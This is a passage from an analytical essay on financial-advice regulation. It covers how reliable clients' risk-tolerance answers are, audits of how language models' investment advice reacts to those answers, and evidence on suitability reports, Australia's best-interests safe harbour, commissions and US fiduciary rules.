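An adviser also knows other things about the client. In the same survey, facts such as age, income, wealth and education predicted 21% of the variation in answers. With both numbers, a standard formula from the theory of testing gives the weight that an answer deserves:

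λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ (rho) is the reliability, R² is the share of the variation that the facts predict, and λ (lambda) is how much of the gap between the client's answer and the predicted answer should count, as a share. With the survey's figures, λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33.

If the total variation in answers is 100 units, 47 reflect real attitudes and 53 are noise. The facts predict 21 units, all of them real, because noise is by definition unrelated to the facts. That leaves 79 units that the facts do not predict, of which 26 are real. So when a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, about a third of the difference is likely to be real. Suppose the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people with the client's age and finances typically choose 2. If the client chooses 3, the best estimate of their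 real attitude is 2.33.

The weight depends heavily on the reliability. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason, and treating those changes as noise understates the question's reliability. In a laboratory study that repeated a similar question after six months, with no crisis in between, the reliability was 0.57. With that figure and the same 21%, λ would be about 0.46.

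Asking more than once also helps. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the average of three equally good questions about the same attitude would have a reliability of 0.73. Averaging reduces the noise from 53 units to about 18, so 26 of the remaining 44 unpredicted units would be real, and the answer should get a weight of about 0.6. This only works if the questions measure the same thing and the errors in the answers are independent. The average Italian form has 34 questions, but they cover mixed subjects, so they are not a substitute for repeated questions about one attitude.

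A firm that applied the formula mechanically could override people who meant what they said. The driver might insist that the money must be safe, while an estimate based on age and savings suggests that similar people usually accept some risk. Suitability rules require the firm to respect the customer's own willingness to take risk, even when it is unusual. The firm can reasonably doubt an answer that differs surprisingly from the estimate, but it shouldn't replace the answer with the estimate.

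### The audit of seven language models

AI assistants now receive the same kind of question, and in October 2026 Bakshi and colleagues tested how much the assistants' advice depends on the answer. For each of 800 households from the survey, they gave seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral the household's age, education, income and wealth, along with the person's answer to the risk question. Each model had to recommend what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. The researchers then repeated the request, changing only the risk answer to the one the same person gave in the other interview.

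When the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, that is roughly $9,000 to $13,000. Across all 800 households, including those whose answer stayed the same, the average was 10 to 16 points. When the researchers sent an identical request twice, the advice moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the effect. Rewording the request also made little difference, even when the researchers told the model to act as a fiduciary.

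Averaged over all households, the advice moved by 20 points for people under 40 and by 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice also moved more when they did.

In one sense the models did what suitability rules require, since they followed the client's stated willingness to take risk. To judge whether they followed it too closely, the researchers compared the models' advice with the advice each would have given if it had used the formula to discount the client's answer. The actual advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much.

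That comparison assumes that the noise in the answers is unrelated to people's true attitudes and to the facts about them, that the retest measures reliability correctly, and that each model's advice rises in a straight line with the answer. It also assumes a correct estimate of how strongly each model would react to an answer it treated as fully reliable. The researchers estimated this by telling the models that the answers were very reliable, but a model may have ignored that statement or overreacted to it. If reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question, six of the models would still react 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the formula implies, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. The basic finding of 24 to 35 points does not depend on any of these assumptions.

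The audit recorded recommendations but not what anybody did with them or how the investments performed, so it did not measure harm. The researchers do not claim to know the right share of stocks for any household, nor do they claim that the models advise worse than people. They cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice, but an adviser who gives everyone much the same portfolio would also appear consistent.

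### Asking again

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to steady the advice. The simplest was to add a line telling the model that answers to the risk question are not very reliable. This made most models' advice steadier, but partly by pulling everybody towards a moderate portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% stocks to 22%, so if the driver's bank did this, it would be ignoring the one thing the driver had insisted on.

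Next, they added the client's answers to three questions about specific investments. The advice became more cautious and varied less for the same client, but for most models it also varied less between clients, by about the same proportion. The extra questions made the advice less personal without making it noticeably more reliable.

The third way was to ask the client. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one, and the adviser asked one fixed question about the change. The client replied in one version that they had picked the wrong statement, and in the other that the change was deliberate. The table shows how each reply changed the models' advice, on average.

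| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a real change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | Full response |
| A warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | About half |
| One clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | Slightly more than full |

The warning weakens the response to both mistakes and changes of mind because it does not distinguish between them, while the clarifying question separates them almost perfectly. This result is a best case, because the scripted clients gave clear answers and the researchers supplied the question. A real client may hesitate, and a real assistant may not think to ask. Still, the result supports a practice that the UK regulator praised in 2011, in which one tool highlighted conflicting answers for the adviser to discuss with the customer.

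For AI assistants, a duty to ask when one uncertain answer would greatly change the advice is therefore more promising than a duty to collect a long list of facts from everyone. A user who wants to know whether a lump on the neck can wait should not have to answer 34 questions, but the assistant may need to ask how long the lump has been there. Providers can find out which answers matter by changing one at a time and comparing the advice. The main audit and its checks cost only about $98 in model fees, and the clarification test cost $64.

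Sometimes the advice should change sharply when one fact changes, as when a user first says that a lump appeared last week and then corrects this to three months ago. A tester would therefore need to know how often people misreport a fact, as well as how strongly the assistant reacts to it. Retest data like those for risk questions may not exist for many other subjects.

A clarifying question can also become a sales technique, as it did when the adviser asked the driver "Would you really sell?" A provider that earns more from one answer than from another has a reason to question only the answers that stand in the way of a sale. A drafter could require the assistant to use the same neutral wording whatever the answer, and to keep both the original answer and the correction so that a supervisor can check whether corrections mostly favour the provider.

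## Matching the advice to the person and recording the reasons

Good answers from a customer protect them only if those answers change the advice. Suitability rules assume that firms that know their customers will give different people different recommendations, and some regimes also require firms to record why a recommendation fits. Canadian research suggests that human advisers tailor their advice much less than the rules assume.

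### How much human advice depends on the client

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 advisers at four large Canadian financial institutions. The firms had recorded each client's risk tolerance, age, income, occupation, investment horizon and financial knowledge. The paper tested how well these facts explained the share of each client's portfolio held in equities.

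Advisers did respond to their clients' risk tolerance. Clients with the lowest tolerance held 40% in equities on average, and those with the highest held 80%. But similar clients often had very different portfolios. All the recorded facts about clients together explained only 12% of the variation in equity shares. Using them to guess each client's share would give errors only about 6% smaller than guessing the overall average every time. The adviser's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding the client facts raised that to 30%.

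Replacing a fairly cautious adviser (at the 25th percentile) with a fairly bold one (at the 75th) raised a client's equity share by 20 percentage points. If the bus driver had taken €60,000 to a Canadian firm, the bolder adviser could have put €12,000 more of it into shares than the cautious one.

Clients might have picked advisers who shared their outlook, in which case differences between advisers would partly reflect differences between their clients. To check, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios moved from the mix common among the old adviser's clients towards the mix common among the new one's. The clients' own preferences do not easily explain that shift.

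The 12% probably understates how much advisers tailored their advice. A client may have had a good reason for an unusual portfolio that no form recorded, such as a plan to buy a house the next year. Clients' answers about risk tolerance are also imprecise, so they could not explain every difference between portfolios even if advisers followed clients' true attitudes perfectly. Neither point explains why the adviser mattered so much, or why advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted their clients'. Clients paid 2.5% of their assets a year, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which simply reduces risk as retirement approaches.

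Canadian law already required advisers to make recommendations that suited the client's goals and risk tolerance. The study does not show that most of them broke this rule. If any equity share between 30% and 60% would suit a client, an adviser who always recommends 30% and one who always recommends 60% both comply. A suitability rule can therefore prevent the worst mismatches without making advice personal, so a drafter who wants personal advice has to require more than suitability.

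### Advisers who believed their own advice

Advisers can also recommend bad products that they sincerely believe in. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two Canadian firms covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The records also include most of the advisers' own investments.

The advisers made the same mistakes with their own money. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. The funds in their own portfolios charged 2.44% a year on average, against 2.35% for their clients' funds. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks. The advisers kept buying these funds after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't doing so only to reassure clients.

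A duty to give reasons would do little about such advisers, because they could honestly write that they expected the fund to beat the market. But the finding does not rule out conflicts of interest in the industry. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues noted that advisers elsewhere may behave differently, and that some firms may deliberately hire people who believe in expensive products.

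The draft also shows how much an adviser's beliefs can cost clients. Those whose advisers were in the bottom tenth for returns on their own portfolios earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than those whose advisers were in the top tenth. When clients are spread across thousands of advisers, they are at least exposed to different mistakes. But if a widely used AI assistant has a mistaken belief about investing, it may pass that belief on to millions of people, even if its provider earns nothing from their investments.

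### What language models respond to

Language models seem to have almost the opposite fault. They respond strongly to the client, but mostly to one answer.

Ross and Lo (*One Size Fits None*, 2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The client profiles were designed so that characteristics such as age, income and savings were almost unrelated to one another. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each language model's recommendations from the profiles, and measured each characteristic's share of the predictive weight. The table shows the weight on the client's stated risk tolerance when predicting the share of the portfolio in equities.

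| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

For GPT-4o without web search, the statistical model explained about 88% of the variation in equity shares, while client characteristics explained only 12% for Foerster and colleagues' Canadian clients. The gap is far too large to dismiss, even though the comparison is rough because an invented client has no circumstances outside the profile, while a real portfolio also reflects old decisions and ignored advice.

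Weighting risk tolerance heavily does not prove that the advice was bad. Ross and Lo accept that no profile has a single correct portfolio, and they did not measure how many recommendations were unsuitable. The danger is that an adviser who mostly follows stated preferences will recommend too much risk to clients like the gambler with no savings.

Newer models still rely heavily on the answer to a question about risk. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 real US households to seven current models eleven times each, changing only that answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever the household's wealth or its members' ages. This is defensible for people who refuse all risk, but it means the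 rest of the profile had no effect on the recommended share.

Ordinary users rarely supply a neat profile, so the advice also depends on what they choose to write. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an assistant, describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. They fed the messages to GPT-5.2 and simulated the outcomes for people who followed its advice every year from age 22, updating any figures in the messages as the simulated people aged.

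On average, the advice was sensible, and would have led more people to own diversified stock funds and build up emergency savings than actually did. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years, although advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. The findings are compatible because the first compares the models with what people do on their own and the second compares them with professionals.

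But the advice varied with who wrote the message. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who got them all right. For people who had not used AI for financial advice before, the gap was 5.7%. Messages from women led to 4.1% less wealth than messages from men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks.

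To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When a woman wrote the message and it was labelled as a woman's, the model recommended a share in diversified stock funds that was 1.5 percentage points lower in a single round of advice. About 1 point of this came from what women wrote and 0.5 from the label. The effect of what women wrote could reflect real differences in what people wanted. The effect of the label is harder to defend, because the model gave different advice on the same request.

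Requiring assistants to collect the missing facts may achieve less than a drafter would hope. GPT-5.2 planned better for job loss and retirement when the researchers replaced people's messages with a structured request, which included full financial details, assumptions about the economy and an instruction to plan over a lifetime in the user's best interest. When they added only the financial details to the original messages, the advice stayed much the same, so most of the improvement came from how the request framed the task. A provider could supply much of that framing without asking the user anything.

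### Suitability reports that say nothing

MiFID II requires a written explanation of the advice, known as a suitability report. In principle, this report should be a useful check because it would reveal advice that ignored the client.

ESMA found in its 2021 review that most firms complied with the formal requirement to provide a report, but a large majority of the reports were generated automatically and contained only standard text with no reference to the client. A typical report read "we have concluded that the above transaction is suitable for you". The driver's bank could sell the same note to the driver and the wealthy options trader and send both of them that sentence.

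Some firms sent no report, or just a screenshot from a data provider's website. Others sent none when they advised a client to sell. When firms advised clients to switch investments, many reports did not properly explain why the benefits outweighed the costs, and some of the explanations were wrong.

Advice can be suitable even when the report uses standard text. In the same review, most firms took what they knew about their clients into account, often with software. When they used software, the report was a by-product of it, and neither the adviser nor the client had much reason to read it closely.

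The duty turned into box-ticking because a vague report takes little effort and is safe for the firm. A supervisor can quickly check whether a report exists and when the client received it, and automatic reports tend to pass both checks. A specific reason takes time to write and can later be used against the firm. If the driver's bank had written that the note suited somebody who could not afford to lose money, the driver could have used that sentence in a complaint.

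A supervisor could catch most of these reports by swapping those of two very different clients and seeing whether anybody notices. If nobody does, the reports don't explain why the advice suits either client.

### Australia's safe harbour

Australia made the link between good advice and a documented process much more explicit, through the safe harbour in its best interests duty. In simplified form, an adviser who relies on it must:

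1. identify the objectives, financial situation and needs that the client has described;
2. identify what the client wants advice about, and which circumstances are relevant to it;
3. ask further questions if the information is clearly incomplete or wrong;
4. decline to advise without the necessary expertise;
5. investigate products that might meet the client's needs, and assess the results;
6. base every judgement on the client's relevant circumstances;
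7. take any other step that would reasonably be regarded as in the client's best interests.

An adviser can complete the first two steps mostly by filling in a form. The fifth and sixth require judgement, and the seventh nearly restates the duty that the safe harbour was supposed to clarify.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advice, tested how this worked at the country's largest advice businesses. For *Financial advice* (2018), reviewers read 200 client files, 40 from the largest advice firm at each of AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank and Westpac. They drew the files at random from new customers whose advisers had told them in February 2015 to put their retirement savings into an account run by the adviser's own group. ASIC's staff reviewed half the files and an outside company reviewed the other half, with similar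 results.

In 75% of the files, the adviser had not shown that they complied with the best interests duty. In 19 files, or about 10%, ASIC had significant concerns that the customer would be worse off, for example because of much higher fees or because a new insurance policy excluded an existing illness. Every adviser had used the safe harbour steps as a framework, but only 49 files showed that the adviser had completed them all.

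One customer was 58, single and without debts or dependants. They earned about A$63,000 a year, had about A$150,000 in retirement savings and hoped to stop work at 65. The adviser recommended moving the savings into the in-house product and buying new insurance. The premium for income protection would rise from A$132 a year to A$7,552. The new policy gave more cover, but the customer could have increased the cover under the existing policy to the recommended level for A$2,658.

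The adviser acknowledged in writing that the customer had not saved enough for retirement and that the premiums would reduce those savings further. Although the adviser had evidently collected the right facts, the written reason for buying the insurance anyway was to protect the customer and the customer's family from debt, and the customer had no debt and no family to protect.

In another file, an adviser told a couple to change retirement funds on the grounds that their existing funds did not offer the type of life insurance they wanted, but at least one of those funds did. The reason sounded personal and would have passed the swapping test, but checking the fund's insurance options would have shown that it was false.

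ASIC noticed some improvement after the duty became mandatory in 2013. Advisers had improved mostly at the steps that are easiest to document, such as recording clients' circumstances, identifying what clients wanted and keeping notes. They still often failed to consider the products a client already had, or to base their judgements on the client's circumstances.

### Missing records and bad advice

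The reviewers worked mainly from the files and did not ask advisers for further explanation, so they could have missed a careful comparison of a client's old and new funds that the adviser had not written down. ASIC warned that failing the review did not mean that the customer was significantly worse off. In 65% of the files it was not concerned about this, because the likely effect was smaller, there seemed to be no effect, or the file did not contain enough information to tell.

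This objection is right about the headline figure of 75%. ASIC counted unclear files as failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how much advice was bad, and it is not comparable with the 4.3% in the UK's random sample. ASIC also looked only at advice to join an in-house product, so its figures are weak evidence about Australian advice in general.

The objection doesn't excuse the advisers, because the law required them to keep records showing they had complied. Most of the problem cases also involved replacing something the client already had, which usually costs money and can mean losing valuable insurance. An adviser who recommends a replacement should be able to show some benefit, and none of the failed files showed that the client would be better off. The 10% is best read as a minimum for this group, since some of the other files contained too little information to judge.

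### The case against the safe harbour

In 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, recommended repealing the safe harbour unless a later review found a clear justification for keeping it. That review, the Quality of Advice Review led by the lawyer Michelle Levy, reported in December 2022.

Levy argued that the rules made advisers concentrate on following and documenting a process rather than on giving good advice. Clients received long documents that firms had written largely to protect themselves, and even simple advice became expensive. She proposed a general duty to give "good advice" and a best interests duty for professional advisers, with no safe harbour. She also wanted to abolish the compulsory written statement of advice, although clients could still ask for written advice.

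ASIC's review supports part of this argument, since every adviser used the framework even though the law did not require it. But ASIC reported no file in which an adviser completed every step and still gave bad advice, which is the failure that critics of safe harbours usually fear. Whenever an adviser missed a step, ASIC also applied the general duty, and the advice failed that test too. The steps were demanding enough to identify the problem files, but many advisers treated the ones that required judgement as boxes to fill in.

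Removing the steps might therefore change less than Levy hoped. Firms that fear a broad duty can write their own checklists, and may keep even more records if they no longer know what is enough. Small firms in particular would lose a guide to what the law expects. But the safe harbour offered little certainty, because an adviser could never be sure of having taken "any other step" that a court might think reasonable. A safe harbour without the judgement steps would be more certain but would protect clients less.

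The government's plan to remove the safe harbour has moved slowly since December 2023. Parliament passed the first changes in July 2024, dealing mainly with fees, consent and advisers' pay. A draft bill in March 2025 proposed replacing the statement of advice with a shorter "client advice record", but left the new best interests duty to later legislation. Until Parliament passes that legislation, the safe harbour remains in section 961B of the Corporations Act, and anyone using Australia as a model should check its current text.

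### What an AI assistant's reasons would prove

A rule could require AI assistants to justify every important recommendation in writing. Assistants would comply easily, and their justifications would look much better than the ones ESMA criticised. The justifications would mention the user's age, savings and plans, and so pass the swapping test. But a human adviser who writes a specific reason has at least had to look at the client's file. An assistant can write a fluent, specific reason for almost any recommendation, so its justification is weak evidence that the facts it mentions affected the advice.

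Ross and Lo's experiment shows that a model's written reasons can become more convincing while its advice becomes less personal. They used two other language models to compare the rationales that each model wrote with and without web search, for 100 clients per model. With web search, GPT-5.4's rationales won 72% of the comparisons for specificity and 83% for depth, yet its portfolios became more alike from one client to the next. The two judging models agreed only moderately, and more similar portfolios are not necessarily worse. But a supervisor who read only the rationales would have concluded that the advice had become more personal.

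To solve this, testers have to change the facts and see whether the advice changes too. Reading more rationales would not be enough, because each one can look reasonable on its own. Suppose an assistant recommends keeping most of the driver's money in deposits "because you are 71 and may need it within three years". A tester can submit the same request for somebody who is 41 and won't need the money for 20 years. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reasons probably did not determine it.

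The driver also said that the money must be safe, and that alone might justify deposits at any age. The tester would therefore have to change the facts in combination as well as one at a time before calling a reason false. The tester should also repeat each version several times, because answers vary by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same request through their whole procedure five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Even so, this is far easier than testing a human adviser, who would remember the first conversation.

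Written reasons would still help the person receiving the advice if they were short and easy to check. The Australian customer could have spotted the mistake in a sentence that said "this assumes you have debts and a family to support". A drafter could require an assistant to list the few facts its recommendation depends on, including any it has guessed, and to name the main alternative and its cost. A user asking about a lump on the neck can't judge a page of medical reasoning, but can correct an assistant that wrongly assumes the lump appeared last week. The provider would then have to show, by changing those facts in tests, that the advice depends on them.

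## Limiting what the adviser gains from bad advice

An adviser can ask the right questions, match the advice to the answers and write down honest reasons, and still recommend the more expensive of two suitable products because it pays the adviser more. Suppose a 50-year-old colleague of the bus driver wants to invest €60,000 for ten years and is comfortable with moderate risk. Suppose also that the driver's bank offers two funds with almost the same mix of shares and bonds.

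| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Commission to the bank | €300 | €1,800 |
| Value after ten years, if the investments earn 4% a year before charges | €84,600 | €76,800 |

Both funds suit the colleague, so a plain suitability rule allows the adviser to recommend either. Choosing Fund B earns the bank an extra €1,500 and costs the colleague about €7,800. A reviewer checking the file would rate the advice suitable. The colleague would probably never complain, because the fund would still have grown by 28% in ten years.

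EU firms must consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs, taking cost into account, and Regulation Best Interest requires US brokers to consider costs too. But two funds are rarely identical, so an adviser who prefers one of them can usually point to a different manager or a better recent year.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) compares two versions of a retirement product that the insurer Prudential sold in 2012. Both had the same 59 investment funds and the same guarantees. One paid the seller 5.5% of the customer's money, locked that money in for four years, and charged the customer 1.55% a year. The other paid the seller 2%, had no lock-up, and charged 1.60% a year. In the last quarter of 2012, customers put $3.18 billion into the version with the higher commission and $240 million into the other.

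Some of those customers had a good reason, since a person who will not need the money for decades loses nothing by locking it in. But customers saved only $50 a year on $100,000, while the seller earned $3,500 more.

### How strongly commission steers sales

The Prudential product was a variable annuity, a retirement product in which an insurer puts the customer's money in investment funds and can later turn it into an income for life. Egan and colleagues studied 2,199 of these annuities sold by 98 US insurers between 2005 and 2020. The top commission averaged about 6% of the money invested, and annuities with higher yearly expenses tended to pay higher commissions.

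Sales were 18% higher when the commission was one percentage point higher, and 42% higher when yearly expenses were one point lower. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the broker receives the commission once and the customer pays the expenses every year. Egan and colleagues assumed that customers keep an annuity for 15 years, and they discounted future costs at 8% a year, which makes one point of yearly expenses worth 8.56% of the original investment. Dividing 42 by 8.56 gives about 4.9% more sales for each 1% of the investment that the customer saves, compared with 18% for each 1% that the broker gains. Sales were therefore almost four times as sensitive to the broker's interest as to the customer's.

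That ratio depends a good deal on the holding period. If customers kept their annuities for only five years, it would be about 1.7. Commission would still matter more than cost, but by much less.

A larger worry is that insurers might pay high commissions on annuities that customers like for some other reason. Egan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing versions of the same annuity, as in the Prudential case. Across 261 groups of versions, a commission about two percentage points higher went with 30% more sales. When they used only the differences in commissions and expenses that came from insurers' own costs, the effects looked even larger. The commission data are imperfect because insurers had to publish only the maximum rate, but such errors would more likely hide an effect than create one.

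Brokers employed by a single insurer reacted about one and a half times as strongly to high expenses as independent brokers did, perhaps because employees worry more about the insurer's reputation. An adviser's independence from any one insurer does not protect customers much if every insurer pays commission.

### What advisers told mystery shoppers

To learn what advisers say to get a sale, which sales figures don't show, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained people with different investment portfolios to US advisers. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, a mistake that tends to earn advisers money. Others held cheap index funds, which earn advisers little. Advisers encouraged the return-chasers, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even to people who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios. Much of that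 advice would pass a suitability test, since an actively managed fund can match a client's risk tolerance.

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studied life insurance sales in India, where one type of policy was clearly better value. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with saving. The paper calculated that term insurance plus a savings account could provide more than six times as much value as a whole life policy. But agents earned far more from whole life policies, because the premiums were much higher and the commission rate usually was too. Agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of 60 pilot visits in which shoppers described needs it would meet.

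The later experiments varied what the shoppers said. The advice improved when a shopper mentioned having already talked to another agent, and got worse when a shopper seemed to know little about insurance. Agents also went along with shoppers' mistaken beliefs about which product they needed, even when the right product would have paid a higher commission. Contradicting a customer risks losing the sale, so an adviser paid by commission has a reason to agree with customers as well as to steer them toward products that pay more.

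In July 2010, India's regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy. Agents then recommended that type less and whole life policies more, which paid them more and didn't require disclosure. A rule that limits what advisers gain from one product can therefore increase sales of a worse one.

Both audits included only advisers who earned commission, so the audits cannot show how much of the bad advice was caused by commission. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds with their own money would probably have failed the US audit because they believed in those funds. Indian commissions were also unusually high. One bank's ceiling for whole life policies was 35% of the first year's premium.

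### The effect of a fiduciary duty

Courts in some US states have ruled that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while brokers in other states had to meet only the suitability standard until 2020. This unplanned difference lets researchers study the effects of a stricter duty by comparing states.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, obtained records of every deferred annuity that one of the five largest US sellers sold between 2013 and 2015. They kept the 22,472 contracts from counties along borders between states where brokers owe a fiduciary duty and states where they do not, because people on either side of these borders are much alike. The states might still differ in other ways, so they also compared sales by advisers registered as both brokers and investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty in every state. If better-informed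 customers or some other law had improved annuity sales on one side of a border, these advisers' sales should have improved as well.

Brokers who owed the duty sold annuities whose returns, adjusted for risk, were 0.20 percentage points a year higher than those sold by brokers who did not. For the advisers with both registrations, the difference was −0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an effect of about 0.25 points a year, or roughly $300 a year on the average broker's contract of $119,400. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.47 points, so the duty probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

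The insurer offered the same annuities on both sides of the border, so the gain came from what brokers chose to sell. They sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities, which credit the customer with part of a stock index's growth and protect against losses. The variable annuities they did sell tended to have more and better-rated investment options.

The duty also reduced the number of broker firms in a county by 16%, or about half a firm, since the average border county had only about three. Local firms were the most affected.

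Bhattacharya and colleagues tested opponents' claim that fiduciary rules merely raise the cost of doing business. If a duty adds only fixed costs, such as lawyers and record-keeping, some firms leave and the rest carry on as before, so the best advice on the market cannot get better. But the study found that it did. Without the duty, 1.3% of brokers' sales had returns more than one percentage point above what the customer's age, the date and the location would predict, compared with 3.3% with the duty.

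In the paper's model of the market, almost all the improvement in advice came from the duty making bad advice more expensive to give, and almost all the departures of firms came from higher fixed costs. Simply barring the worst firms would have driven out more firms and improved advice less, because it would not have changed how the others behaved. A drafter should therefore make bad advice expensive to give, for example through liability, and minimise the paperwork every firm must do.

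The study is limited to one seller's products over three years. It calculates returns as if customers always made the best use of their contracts, although allowing for some early withdrawals barely changed the result. The most awkward finding is that firms operating on both sides of a border did not sell annuities with higher risk-adjusted returns where the duty applied, which they should have done if the duty changed each firm's behaviour. Other features of their annuities did improve, and the researchers suggest that chance may explain the missing effect on returns, but the finding is still a reason for some caution about the model.

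Yuan (2025) found a similar pattern in municipal bond funds. Brokers in states where they owed a fiduciary duty moved away from products that pay commission, and the expenses of funds sold through brokers fell more in those states than in others.

### The federal rule of 2016

The US Department of Labor tried to extend a fiduciary duty to everyone who advised on retirement savings. President Obama announced the proposal in February 2015, and the department issued the rule in April 2016. The rule allowed commissions only if certain conditions were met, including acknowledging the duty in writing and having policies to reduce conflicts of interest. Part of the rule took effect in June 2017, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in March 2018.

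Firms changed what they sold before the deadline. According to Egan and colleagues, sales of the most expensive 25% of variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while sales of the cheapest 25% fell by 9%. Insurers also stopped selling some expensive products and introduced cheaper ones.

The cheap annuities are a much weaker comparison group than the advisers across a state border. The rule applied to them too, and some brokers probably moved customers from expensive annuities to cheap ones, so the gap between 52% and 9% overstates the effect on either group. The stock market also fell in early 2016, which may have put people off variable annuities in general, but that does not explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much more.

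Many customers bought fixed indexed annuities instead of variable ones. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion a quarter, but sales of variable and fixed indexed annuities together fell by only 5%, so indexed annuities must have replaced more than half of the lost sales. This was probably an improvement, given what Bhattacharya and colleagues found about returns. But the adviser's conflict of interest shrank only slightly, because indexed annuities paid an average commission of 5.5%, compared with 6.4% for variable ones. The customer's costs also became harder to see, because the insurer usually takes its margin out of the index growth instead of charging a visible fee.

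Brokers' response to commissions did not change either. Among annuities with the same expenses and features, those with higher commissions outsold the others by as much after the proposal as before it. The rule seems to have made brokers afraid of selling expensive products, but not less responsive to commissions.

Sales remained more sensitive to expenses in 2019 and 2020, after the court had struck down the rule. Firms may have kept the systems they had paid for, or expected states to pass their own rules. Or the rule may mainly have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Expenses were already falling before 2015, and when Egan and colleagues removed that earlier trend, the sharp drop of 2016 and 2017 faded away by early 2020.

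Egan and colleagues found no sign that brokers had abandoned small customers, as the industry had warned they would. Sales of annuities with low minimum investments did not fall relative to sales of other annuities. But a minimum investment is only a rough measure of a customer's wealth, and the data do not include people who stopped getting advice.

### What Regulation Best Interest changed

Regulation Best Interest, which still allows commissions, filled the gap that the court left. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, questioned firms before and after the change. It compared 225 firms' answers about 2018, under the old suitability rule, with their answers about the first year of the new one (NASAA, 2021). Of these firms, 93% had not stopped selling any type of product because of the regulation, and 76% had not added any restrictions. The association focused particularly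 on four types of product that it considered complex, costly and risky.

| Share of firms that recommended | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable annuities | 68% | 67% |
| Property trusts not traded on an exchange | 29% | 26% |
| Private securities | 26% | 28% |
| Leveraged or inverse exchange-traded funds | 23% | 9% |
| None of the four | 11% | 23% |

In a statement on the results, NASAA complained that 65% of firms did not discuss cheaper or less risky products when they recommended these products. But the share of firms that recommended none of the four doubled, which is more progress than NASAA suggested when it called most firms "fairly stagnant". The figures count firms, not sales, so a firm that sold one variable annuity in a year counts as much as one that sold thousands.

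*Brokerages, alts advocates dispute state regulators' Reg BI assessment* (InvestmentNews, 2021) reports that brokerages and promoters of alternative investments disputed the assessment. Several firms told the state regulators that they had already reformed in response to the Department of Labor's rule, so 2018 was a misleading starting point. NASAA replied that it did not matter when or why a firm had improved. The firms are right that it matters for judging the regulation, though NASAA's answer is fair for a regulator who wants to know how customers fare now. The annuity data support the firms, because the big shift away from expensive products came in 2016.

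Inspectors from 25 states then carried out more than 200 examinations in the second and third years. NASAA's *National Examination Initiative Phase II (B)* (2023) reports that many firms had capped the share of a customer's wealth that could go into hard-to-sell property trusts, typically at 10%, and had tightened the limits for older customers. Some had bought tools for comparing costs. But firms still relied on financial incentives to sell the risky products, and few considered an ordinary listed property fund before recommending an unlisted one. Some advisers only ticked a box to confirm that they had discussed "other investment options" with the client. Each state chose which firms to inspect, so the report gives no reliable rates.

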